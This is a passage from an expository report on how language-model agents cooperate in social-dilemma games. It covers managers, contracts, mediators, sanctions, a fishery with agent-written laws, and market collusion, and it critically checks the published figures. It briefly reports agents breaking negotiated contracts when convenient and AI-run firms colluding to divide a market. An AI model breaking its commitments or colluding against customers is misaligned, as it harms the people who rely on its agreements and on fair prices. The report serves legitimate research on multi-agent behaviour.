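GPT-4o and Grok show the clearest mismatch between contributing and managing. GPT-4o contributed reliably in silent groups, but its groups earned only 279 tokens per agent above the starting balance under a permanent manager, the second-lowest amount. Grok gave almost nothing in silent groups, but its groups earned 330 under a permanent manager, close to Claude's 340. Across all six models, the rank correlation between silent cooperation and earnings under a permanent manager is about 0.5, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

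The ranking of managers stayed the same when the job carried a salary or a cost, but not across the three ways of choosing a manager, although Seyedin and colleagues describe it as identical throughout. Gemini ranked above Grok when managers were elected or rotated, and GPT-4o tied with DeepSeek when the job rotated.

The earnings are hard to reconcile with the rules. When managing cost 3 tokens a round, GPT-4o groups contributed 14.8 tokens on average, which creates a total gain of about 890 tokens over 20 rounds. A manager that spent its entire reward budget every round would add 400 after paying for the rewards, and managing would cost 60. The total could therefore be at most about 1,230, but the published figure is 1,298. Even 1,230 would require GPT-4o to use its rewards constantly, and Seyedin and colleagues describe it as rarely using its powers. Such errors probably don't explain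 the large gap between Claude and Qwen, but the order of the models in the middle is unreliable.

### Beliefs about the other players

Seyedin and colleagues also told agents that the other players were human, AI, a mixture or unknown. Five of the six models cooperated 96–100% of the time in every case, and Qwen's rate varied by eight percentage points. They conclude that institutions, rather than beliefs about opponents, drive the models' behaviour. But an agent that cut its contribution from 20 tokens to 1 because of who it thought it was playing would still have counted as cooperating.

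Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told four models that their opponent in a two-player public goods game was either "another AI agent" or a copy of themselves. When both players had instructions to maximise their own points, telling the models that their opponent was a copy raised contributions by 2.0 to 3.3 points out of 10. With neutral instructions, it changed contributions by about half a point or less. The larger effect almost disappeared when Long and Teplica reworded the prompt, stopped asking for reasons and stopped repeating the opponent's name each round.

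A more specific belief had a much larger effect in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026). The prompt gave the model a score for how similar its partner was before they played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. Many of them reasoned that a similar partner would probably make the same choice. Suppose the partner copies the player's choice with probability p and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used earlier in this report, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when p is above one third. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every score, often treating the partner's choice as independent of its own. Similarity scores had much less effect in games with more than two players, which may be one reason beliefs seemed not to matter in groups of five.

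Model names can also affect whom agents support. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 9 to 25 agents from several model families had to elect a leader with 75% of the votes. When agents could see one another's family names, they formed factions by family, although nothing in the task rewarded it. The factions followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours, so the agents weren't just recognising similar writing. Agreeing on a leader took about 40% more rounds with true family labels than with none.

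Revealing model names in the mixed groups of the Hierarchical Game was very unlikely to produce such factions, because each group had five different models and no agent had another member of its own family to side with.

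## Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

A manager has to spend tokens to fine free-riders, so a selfish one may not do it. Game theorists have studied institutions under which even a purely selfish player can do best by cooperating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them: repeating the game, showing players one another's records, offering a mediator, and letting players sign contracts. On a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates, the average score was 0.07 with no institution and 0.80 with contracts. Almost all the models defected without an institution, so their behavior there could not show which of them would do well with one.

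### The models and the dilemmas

The study has six entries from five models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, which was entered once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels. Each model stated a probability for each action, and the program drew an action from those probabilities.

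The models played four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep 1 point or contribute it, and the pool grows by half.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Undercutting a price of 5 with 4 therefore pays 6, and the same reasoning leads both sellers down to 2.
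- In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest with the second, who decides whether to share the returns. If both cooperate, they get 10 each. If the second player keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. Without the investment, they get 4 each if the second player doesn't share.

Selfish players who reason through any of these games should defect if they play it only once. Tewolde and colleagues ran nearly every combination of models three times, including models against copies of themselves, and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

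### How each institution makes cooperation pay

Repetition works through the threat of retaliation. After each round of the prisoner's dilemma there is an 80% chance of another, so a game lasts five rounds on average. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Always cooperating earns 2 points in each of five expected rounds, or 10 in total. Always defecting earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other four, or 7. Cooperation is the better choice whenever the chance of another round is above one half. Since no round is known to be the last, the backward induction that undermines cooperation in a ten-round game can't start. (To reduce the role of luck, the program actually plays 15 rounds and gives later ones less weight.)

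Under reputation, each player meets a new partner every round and sees that partner's recent games. The payoffs add up the same way, provided future partners punish a defector, but it can be hard to tell who deserves punishment. Suppose agent A defected against agent B last round. If B had previously exploited a cooperator, A was punishing B and should keep its good reputation. If B had a clean record, A was free-riding. The simpler version shows only A's own games, so players can't distinguish these cases. The fuller version also shows B's earlier games, those of B's earlier partners, and so on.

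A mediator is a program that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all players can read. Take a mediator that cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. One player's points are then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Player delegates** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

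Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns more if the partner delegates too. This depends on the mediator's plan. If the mediator always cooperated for anyone who delegated, the other player could defect and collect 3 points, so delegating would be as risky as cooperating.

Contracts change the payoffs directly. Suppose the two players agree that anyone who cooperates collects 2 points from the other. The payments cancel if both cooperate, so the points become:

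| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Player defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 1 point more than defecting, whatever the partner does. Any payment above 1 point would be enough, because a player gives up 1 point by cooperating.

The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, then voted for every proposal it approved of. The program added the winning proposal to the game, breaking ties at random. A contract took effect only if every player then signed it.

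### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four institutions can support cooperation among selfish players. Their theorem uses Nash equilibrium, in which no player can earn more by changing only its own strategy, and a stricter version called subgame perfect equilibrium. The stricter version must meet the same condition from every point in the game onward, including points the players never reach, so it rules out threats that nobody would want to carry out.

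The theorem applies to any game that has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it. Under mediation or contracts, players can obtain the better outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. The same holds for repetition and the fuller version of reputation if the chance of another round is high enough. In the proof, everyone plays their part in the better outcome and switches to the original Nash equilibrium if anyone deviates.

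The simpler version of reputation has only the weaker guarantee, a Nash equilibrium. The same is true of repetition and the fuller version of reputation when players see only recent rounds, and in the experiment they saw only the last three. That should still be enough to deter defection in the prisoner's dilemma, because a defector gains 1 point immediately but loses an average of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points over three rounds of punishment.

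Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of these institutions. If the partner always defects, cooperating in a repeated game earns 0 points instead of 1 and doesn't change the partner's later moves, while delegating to the mediator earns the same 1 point as defecting. Signing a contract has no effect if the other player refuses to sign. Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that a proof that a cooperative equilibrium exists doesn't show that a language model will recognise it or play it correctly.

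### Scores with and without an institution

Without an institution, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about 20% of the time in the public goods game. Reasoning doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-30B and the version of Gemini without reasoning also defected. The instruction to maximise points may explain much of the defection, because defecting is the correct way to follow that instruction in a one-shot game.

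Affonso's 69% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is consistent with this result, because it comes mostly from repeated games, and Tewolde and colleagues count repetition as an institution.

The table gives each model's average score over the four games.

| Model | None | Fuller reputation | Simpler reputation | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
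| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| **Average** | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

A model can score above 1 under contracts because it can collect payments from the others.

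The baseline predicts so little partly because of a floor effect. Without an institution, five of the six entries score between 0.09 and 0.14, and their order is not meaningful. Those small gains come mostly from exploiting GPT-4o, since two defectors who meet score 0. Under mediation, the same five range from 0.58 to 0.87. The public goods game is the clearest example because its results varied little between repetitions. At baseline, the five earned between 1.03 and 1.04 points. With a mediator, Qwen3-30B earned 1.16, GPT-5.2 earned 1.22 and the other three earned 1.33.

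Kundu and colleagues tested nine mostly newer models, and all except GPT-4o also defected essentially every time in this prisoner's dilemma when the prompt didn't mention similarity. When the prompt gave a similarity score, as described earlier, of 80%, six of these eight models always cooperated, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time and GPT-5.4 Mini never did.

GPT-4o cooperated most at baseline but earned by far the least under mediation, probably because it randomises. Tewolde and colleagues describe cases in which GPT-4o worked out that one action was best and then submitted a mixture anyway, to "stay unpredictable". At baseline, a player that picks at random cooperates half the time, which looks generous. Under a mediator like the one above, the same player often fails to delegate, and it then gets at most 1 point from a partner that did. Kundu and colleagues also found that a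 later version of GPT-4o mixed its choices at every level of similarity. GPT-4o's baseline cooperation is therefore weak evidence that it is willing to cooperate.

### From payoffs to cooperation rates

These scores measure what a model earned, which can differ greatly from how often it cooperated. Under fuller reputation, Gemini with reasoning earned 0.95 points in the public goods game, the lowest of the six models. A player that never contributes earns at least 1 point in that game, so Gemini must have contributed and lost points by doing so. Qwen3-30B earned the most, 1.15 points, partly because others contributed, and it may well have cooperated less than Gemini.

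Scores averaged over all models are easier to convert into cooperation rates. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives the partner 2, so the average payoff is 1 plus the cooperation rate. In the public goods game, it is 1 plus half the cooperation rate. Each figure in the first two columns of the next table, calculated from the appendix of *CoopEval*, is therefore both an average score and a cooperation rate. The cooperation rates include moves a mediator makes for players.

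| Institution | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Fuller reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Simpler reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

The other two columns can't be read as cooperation rates. In the traveler's dilemma, the average depends only on the lower of the two prices. In the trust game, the total is 20 points if the first player invests and 8 if it doesn't, whatever the second player does. The average score therefore measures only how often the first player invested, and a pair would score a perfect 1 even if the second player kept all the money.

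Contracts outperform mediation overall almost entirely because of the public goods game. In the other three games the two are within five points of each other, and repetition outperforms both in the trust game. The number of players probably contributes to the public goods gap. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, and about 70% of three-player groups contain at least one of them, compared with 56% of pairs. If a mediator cooperates only when everyone delegates, one player who doesn't delegate stops it from cooperating for the whole group. Some of the mediators were also badly designed. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposals made delegating an equilibrium, but the share was about 22 points lower in the other two games. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, and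 models signed the winning contract at very high rates.

In a further experiment, Kundu and colleagues calculated the similarity scores from the models' answers to test questions. The models cooperated about 72% of the time when the score came from moral dilemmas or personality questions, but less than 2% of the time when it came from a very hard exam on which their answers seldom agreed. Kundu and colleagues rank the 72% versions second among all the institutions, just ahead of mediation, but they appear to compare a result from the prisoner's dilemma with averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, mediation reached 83% and repetition 77%, so the 72% versions would rank below both.

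### Three repetitions

With only three repetitions of each combination, one unusual game can change a model's rank. This probably explains Claude's low score in the public goods game with contracts. Claude averaged 0.85 points (margin of error 0.62), less than it would have earned if everyone had defected. If that margin is the standard error over the three repetitions, the figures are consistent with two ordinary repetitions at about 1.47 points and one at about −0.40. The margins for Qwen3-30B and both versions of Gemini are also consistent with one unusual repetition, in which they together gained about as much as Claude lost. Claude seems to have signed one or more contracts that made it lose many points.

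Without that repetition, Claude's overall score under contracts would rise from 0.56 to about 0.87, moving it from fifth place to third. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. They accept that results for single combinations may not be statistically significant and base their conclusions on totals. The differences between institutions are large enough to remain despite a chance result like this one, but many of the differences between models are not.

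### Why reputation did so little

Reputation was the least effective institution, and its fuller version did worse than the simpler one despite having the stronger theoretical guarantee. The models' reasoning under reputation mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies 58% of the time, far more than under any other institution. Tewolde suggests that a contract is easy to use because it states the new incentives outright, whereas reputation requires a player to interpret a history, make predictions from it and decide how to respond.

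Some of the models' behaviour is hard to explain as a sensible use of the records. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma under simpler reputation also fell from 54% to 32% as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. Theory predicts the opposite, because a good reputation should be more valuable when the game is likely to last longer.

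Individual models' scores were erratic too. Under fuller reputation, Gemini without reasoning earned 1.89 points per round when it saw two rounds of history, 1.09 with three and 1.80 with four. Nothing in the game explains the drop at three. Either small changes in the prompt have large effects or three repetitions of the experiment are too few, and in both cases the ranking of the models under reputation means little.

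The main comparison used three rounds of history and an 80% chance of another round. Tewolde and colleagues tried five such settings in the prisoner's dilemma, and this one produced the lowest cooperation under both repetition and the fuller form of reputation. In the other four settings, cooperation under repetition was 84–86%, about the same as under mediation and contracts.

Tewolde warns that the study compares particular versions of each institution. For example, the players had no way to agree on which behaviour should earn a bad reputation, and a reputation system with a shared rule might do much better. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) explores another design, in which self-interested agents gossip publicly and no two meet more than once.

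### Contracts that nobody can break

The program in *CoopEval* makes contract payments automatically, so a model can refuse to sign but can't avoid paying once it has signed. Real agreements often lack this advantage. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested agents that negotiated contracts in ordinary language and then had to carry them out. The agents broke the contracts when it was convenient. Telling them not to, or having them deal with each other repeatedly, reduced the violations but often left them with considerably less to gain.

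*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested enforced contracts in a richer setting. Two copies of a model cross a small board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards at least one of them needs help. In one version, the players promise to pay for each other's later moves but can break those promises. A contract makes the payments automatic, and in the strictest form a player that can't pay scores zero. The study found that such contracts can improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieves. The two studies suggest that the 0.80 for contracts depends heavily on enforcement, so a model's willingness to sign is poor evidence that it would keep its word without enforcement.

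### When better earners spread

The averages so far assume that all six entries are equally common, but people might copy or switch to whichever model earns most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of selection. The entries start with equal shares of a population. At each of 1,000 steps, the program multiplies each entry's share by e raised to 0.1 times that entry's average payoff against the current population, then rescales the shares to add up to one.

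Small advantages compound quickly under this rule. If a model earned 0.1 points more than a rival at every step, the ratio of its share to the rival's would grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The outcome is close to winner-takes-all, and an error in the measured payoffs could decide which model wins.

| Institution | Average score, equal shares | Average score after selection |
|---|---|---|
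| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without an institution, models that cooperate lose points to those that don't, so GPT-4o dies out and the little cooperation there was disappears with it. With an institution, models that cooperate reliably with one another earn the most and take over. The table omits reputation because models change partners every round under it, so there is no fixed payoff for one model against another.

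Selection can also change how the models rank. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B ranked second best when all the entries were equally common and second worst once the population had adapted. A good score in a mixed population may depend on partners that selection later removes.

No model changes its behaviour in these simulations. The near-perfect scores come from populations made up of the models best suited to each institution. Developers who trained a model to earn more might also teach it to exploit weaknesses in a contract. Tewolde includes tests with stronger and more exploitative agents as future work.

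## Models that choose or write their own rules

In the experiments so far, the researchers decided which rules applied. Workers in the experiment by Seyedin and colleagues could not leave a manager who fined them, and players in *CoopEval* could refuse a contract but could not pick a different institution. Two other experiments gave agents more control over the rules. In one, agents decided every round whether to join a group whose members could punish and reward one another. In the other, they wrote laws for a shared fishery and voted on them.

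### What an optional institution tests

Comparing groups with and without a penalty shows how the penalty changes behaviour, provided players can't choose which group they join. If they can choose, the group with penalties may contribute more because its members fear being punished, or because generous players were more likely to join. But unlike an imposed rule, an optional one can show whether players agree to be bound by it and whether it lasts when those it punishes can leave.

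*Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes the best-known test with people, which Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published in *Science* in 2006. They had 84 people play for 30 rounds in groups of 12. At the start of each round, players chose a community with sanctions or one without. Each player then received 20 tokens for a public goods game with the others in their community, in which contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Finally, everyone received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning community could spend on punishing or rewarding one another. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one.

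Only 36.9% chose the community with sanctions in the first round. They earned less than the others (38.1 tokens against 44.4), largely because of heavy punishment. From round five, high contributors under sanctions earned more than free-riders in the other community, and people moved to the sanctioning community. By the last round, 92.9% had joined it, and its members gave 19.4 of their 20 tokens. Contributions in the other community had fallen to zero.

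Giving seems to have depended on both who chose sanctions and the rule itself. In the first round, before anyone had punished anyone, people who chose sanctions gave 12.7 tokens on average, compared with 7.3 in the other community. But 80.3% of those who later switched to the sanctioning community gave more when they switched, and 27.1% went from giving nothing to giving everything.

In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The findings held up fully in five laboratories and more weakly in Oxford and Warsaw. Players mostly did not show the initial reluctance to choose sanctions seen in the original experiment. Between 53% and 69% chose sanctions in the first round, and between 64% and 97% did so in the last.

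### The second dilemma

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the same choice, with the same endowments and prices. Seven agents, all running on one model, played for 15 rounds.

Sanctions create their own dilemma, because punishing costs the punisher but can benefit the whole group. If all seven agents are in the sanctioning group, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens ends up with about 15.4 more than if it had contributed them. The others have to spend six punishment tokens to cancel that gain. If the free-rider then starts contributing, each of the others earns about 4.6 tokens more per round. An agent that spent all six tokens itself would recover the cost in two rounds, but it would do better if someone else paid. If every agent waits for the others to pay, nobody punishes and the free-rider keeps its gain.

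Among people, this second dilemma became milder over time. Once nearly everyone contributed, there was little left to punish. In the last ten rounds, high contributors who punished earned 98.7% as much as those who didn't.

### How the models used the choice

The agents could not send messages, but they saw anonymous records of everyone's choices in the last five rounds. The prompts set no goal, whereas Seyedin and colleagues told their agents to maximise their earnings. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the games in early 2025 with four conventional models and with OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini series, which developers call reasoning models because they are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Most models played five games, but to save money the researchers ran only one each with o1-preview and the high-effort setting of o3-mini.

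The table gives averages over all rounds. Free-riding here means giving five tokens or fewer. The last column is estimated from the published contributions and earnings. A reward only moves a token between agents, while a punishment token destroys four, one of the punisher's and three of the target's. The earnings missing from each group therefore indicate how much its members punished.

| Model | Pattern over time | Joined sanctioning group (%) | Contribution (of 20) | Free-riding (%) | Punishments per reward | Punishment tokens per agent per round |
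|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Rising | 99.6 | 18.7 | 0 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | Rising | 58.9 | 14.9 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Rising | 98.5 | 14.3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | Rising | 97.5 | 13.7 | 0 | 0.00 | under 0.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Unstable | 70.5 | 12.6 | 29.5 | 0.88 | 2.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Fixed | 100 | 11.1 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Fixed | 42.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
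| o1-preview | Unstable | 47.6 | 9.2 | 51.4 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| o1-mini | Falling | 28.0 | 5.4 | 69.3 | 0.60 | 0.9 |

In the rising pattern, agents started with moderate contributions and increased them. One Llama agent gave 10 tokens in the first round, 18 in the third and all 20 by the sixth. The o1-mini agents started at similar levels, then left the sanctioning group and stopped contributing. One o3-mini agent at medium effort gave 10 tokens in all 15 rounds. The two unstable models swung between cooperation and defection, but each played only one game.

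Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that Llama matched or exceeded people in contributions and in joining the sanctioning group. The figures are not quite comparable, because the 92.9% of people who joined the sanctioning group is from the last round only, and the average human contribution of 18.3 tokens excludes everyone in the community without sanctions.

The models also enforced differently from people, who used 1.66 punishments for every reward. Every model used more rewards than punishments. If the published ratios count tokens, Llama and DeepSeek agents spent most of their enforcement tokens on rewards. One Llama agent chose to reward all the others equally. If every member did this, each would get back roughly what it spent, and contributors would gain nothing over free-riders. Gürerk found that people's contributions rose after punishments but not after rewards, and that cooperation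 declined in communities that could only reward.

Sanctions may therefore have had little to do with Llama's generosity. In a single game where punishment took one token from the target instead of three, Llama agents still gave 18.8 tokens on average. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the same model cooperated in at least 99.5% of its decisions in a public goods game, however many past rounds its prompt included. If Llama contributes almost everything anyway, it has no reason to avoid a group that punishes free-riders.

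The reasoning models also took part in enforcement. Only members of the sanctioning group could punish, and the o1-mini agents that joined spent about three tokens each per round on punishment, compared with about one for Llama agents. But the sanctioning group had trouble keeping its o1-mini members. One agent joined in the first round and gave 10 tokens, but the others punished it so heavily that its payoff was about −11. It moved to the other group in round two, gave nothing, and was still free-riding in round ten.

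Under an imposed rule, that agent would have had to stay in the group and give more, accept further fines or retaliate. The Qwen models that Teo tested under compulsory peer punishment retaliated little. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it handed out in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12.

### The dispute over reasoning

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate, but their evidence for heavy free-riding comes mainly from o1-mini. The other two models that often free-rode played one game each. All the reasoning models came from one developer, and three of the five entries are o3-mini at different reasoning settings. Its contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and 12.6, although the high setting also free-rode most often. The researchers also prompted every model to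 write out its reasoning with each decision, so the conventional models did some reasoning too.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, covered more developers. They compared conventional and reasoning versions of models from four companies in one-shot games, with 100 trials of each. In their public goods game, four players each gave everything or nothing and the pool doubled. The cooperation rates, in percent, were these:

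| Conventional version → reasoning version | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Cooperation fell in every row, but by very different amounts. It changed least in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gives the cleanest comparison because the same model was tested with reasoning off and on. DeepSeek V3 mostly defected even without reasoning, although it never free-rode in the repeated games of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues.

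Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through the public goods game in steps, and with 15 steps its cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. This is stronger evidence that reasoning matters, because the model stayed the same. However, GPT-4o generated the steps itself, and in one printed example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", which would probably reduce giving.

Reasoning models can also make their partners less cooperative. When two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents played together for ten rounds, GPT-4o started at about 95% cooperation and o1 at about 20%. Their rates converged, and the group's overall rate ended below 50%. Groups of only GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of only o1.

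Later results weaken the link between reasoning and free-riding. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defected in one-shot games with or without reasoning. Affonso switched reasoning on in two models and found that it barely changed cooperation. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared an older generation of conventional models with a newer generation of reasoning models. They caution that the generations also differ in training data, scale and safety tuning, so a difference between them can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

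The older models' cooperation may also not have been deliberate. De Melo and colleagues included a "harmony game", in which cooperating is each player's best choice whatever the other does. The newer models cooperated almost every time, while the older ones did so less reliably, which suggests that the older models understood the payoffs less well. Llama's stated reasons also suggest some misunderstanding. One agent argued that giving all 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff", although in a group of seven each token it gave returned only 0.23 tokens to it. Rewards from the others might have made up the difference, but the agent may also have misjudged the game.

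In these studies, the reasoning versions of several models from around early 2025 defected much more than the non-reasoning versions. This doesn't show that reasoning makes language models selfish in general, and in the fishery described below, reasoning helped groups survive.

### A fishery with its own laws

The fishery comes from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. In it, language models share a stock of fish that collapses if they catch too much. In the original experiments, smaller models often overfished until the stock collapsed.

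*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, September 2026) added lawmaking. Five agents, all running on the same model, fish for up to 12 rounds. The fish they leave double after each round, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round. An agent that falls short and has no savings starves and leaves the game permanently.

After each harvest, the agents talk, and each may propose a law written as a short computer program. Laws can cap catches, fine offenders, move resources between agents or remove members. The software tests each proposal on a copy of the game and shows voters its immediate effects. A law that wins a majority takes effect automatically and stays in force until the agents change it. No agent has to spend its own resources on enforcing it, so the second dilemma largely disappears. The hard part is now writing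 a good law and getting the others to vote for it.

Eight models played each scenario five times with lawmaking and five times without. Agents in the groups without laws could still talk, so communication doesn't explain the differences. Rehm counts a community as intact if it lasts all 12 rounds and nobody starves.

| Scenario | Lake capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Catch five agents need | Intact without laws (%) | Intact with laws (%) |
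|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5 | 75.0 |
| Duress | Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0 | 2.5 |

Under abundance, lawmaking raised survival by 22.5 percentage points, from 21 of 40 games to 30, but this result is uncertain. If lawmaking had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time, or 21% after correcting for the six comparisons that Rehm made.

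The effect also varied by model. With laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no intact communities to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one. Mistral Large 3 had none either way. Without laws, Haiku and Mistral Large 3 both scored zero, but for opposite reasons. Haiku's agents overfished in every round and destroyed the stock within about three rounds. Mistral Large 3's agents never overfished, but most of them starved even though the lake could have fed them all. A catch limit, the most common kind of proposal, can prevent overfishing but not this kind of starvation, which may be why laws helped only Haiku.

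### Voting on who has to leave

Under fatal scarcity, the lake can sustain four agents but not five, so a group without reserves has to shrink to survive. A group that deliberately removes members can still count as "intact", because removal doesn't count as starvation. The only group to succeed in this scenario, made up of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, passed a law removing four of its five members, including the law's author, and three of those four voted for it.

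Agents often proposed removals but rarely approved them. Across the three scenarios, laws whose preview named an agent to be removed made up 16.9% of the 2,171 proposals. Only 1.6% of these removal proposals passed, compared with 35.4% of proposed catch limits. Under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 removal proposals would have removed at least two agents at once.

To find out why voters rejected removals, Rehm took one law from a game and showed versions of it to all eight models. When the law would remove a named agent immediately, 8.3% of votes were in favour. When it would act only in a later round, so the preview showed no victim, support rose to 54.7%, even though two thirds of those voters mentioned the removal when explaining their votes. Adding the future victim's name reduced support to 32.6%.

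Willingness to leave also depended heavily on the prompt. In a separate test under fatal scarcity, models accepted their own removal in 34% of votes with no added note, 91% with a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% with a note about self-interest. An agent's vote is therefore poor evidence of a stable attitude to self-sacrifice.

Rehm tried three changes under fatal scarcity. Turning on extended reasoning raised the number of intact communities from one in 40 to 11, and so did giving the group a treasury of 100 units at the start. But all 11 successes with reasoning involved removing members, while ten of the 11 with a treasury kept all five agents alive. Whether reasoning made the models more cooperative here depends on whether voting to exile a member counts as cooperation. The third change, letting one agent make laws without a vote, produced six intact communities.

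The best model depended on the institution. With a treasury, Qwen 3.5 Flash kept its community intact in all five games, while the larger Qwen 3.5 122B did so in none. With a single lawmaker, Flash succeeded in none and 122B in four. Five games per model is a small sample, but gaps this wide in opposite directions are hard to attribute to chance. Without laws, neither model had kept any community intact under fatal scarcity, and each had kept three of five intact under abundance. Flash did better only under duress, where it kept two of five communities intact and 122B kept none.

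## Written rules and enforced penalties in simulated markets and workplaces

In Rehm's fishery, the software applied every law that passed, so no agent could ignore one. But many rules in markets and workplaces are only text until somebody notices a violation and acts on it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared written and enforced rules in an experiment where language models ran two rival firms that could collude by dividing a market between them. A written ban in the prompt made almost no difference, while monitoring backed by fines cut the most severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%.

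Cooperation is harmful in this setting because customers can end up paying more if the firms solve the social dilemma between them.

### How two firms divide a market

Both firms make two products, A and B. Each round, each firm decides how much of each to make, up to 100 units altogether. The price of a product depends on how much of it the two firms make between them:

price = 100 − (total quantity)/2

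Firm 1 can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. The firms can't send messages. Each agent's prompt contains an instruction to maximise its firm's long-run profit, the recent history of the market and the agent's own earlier notes.

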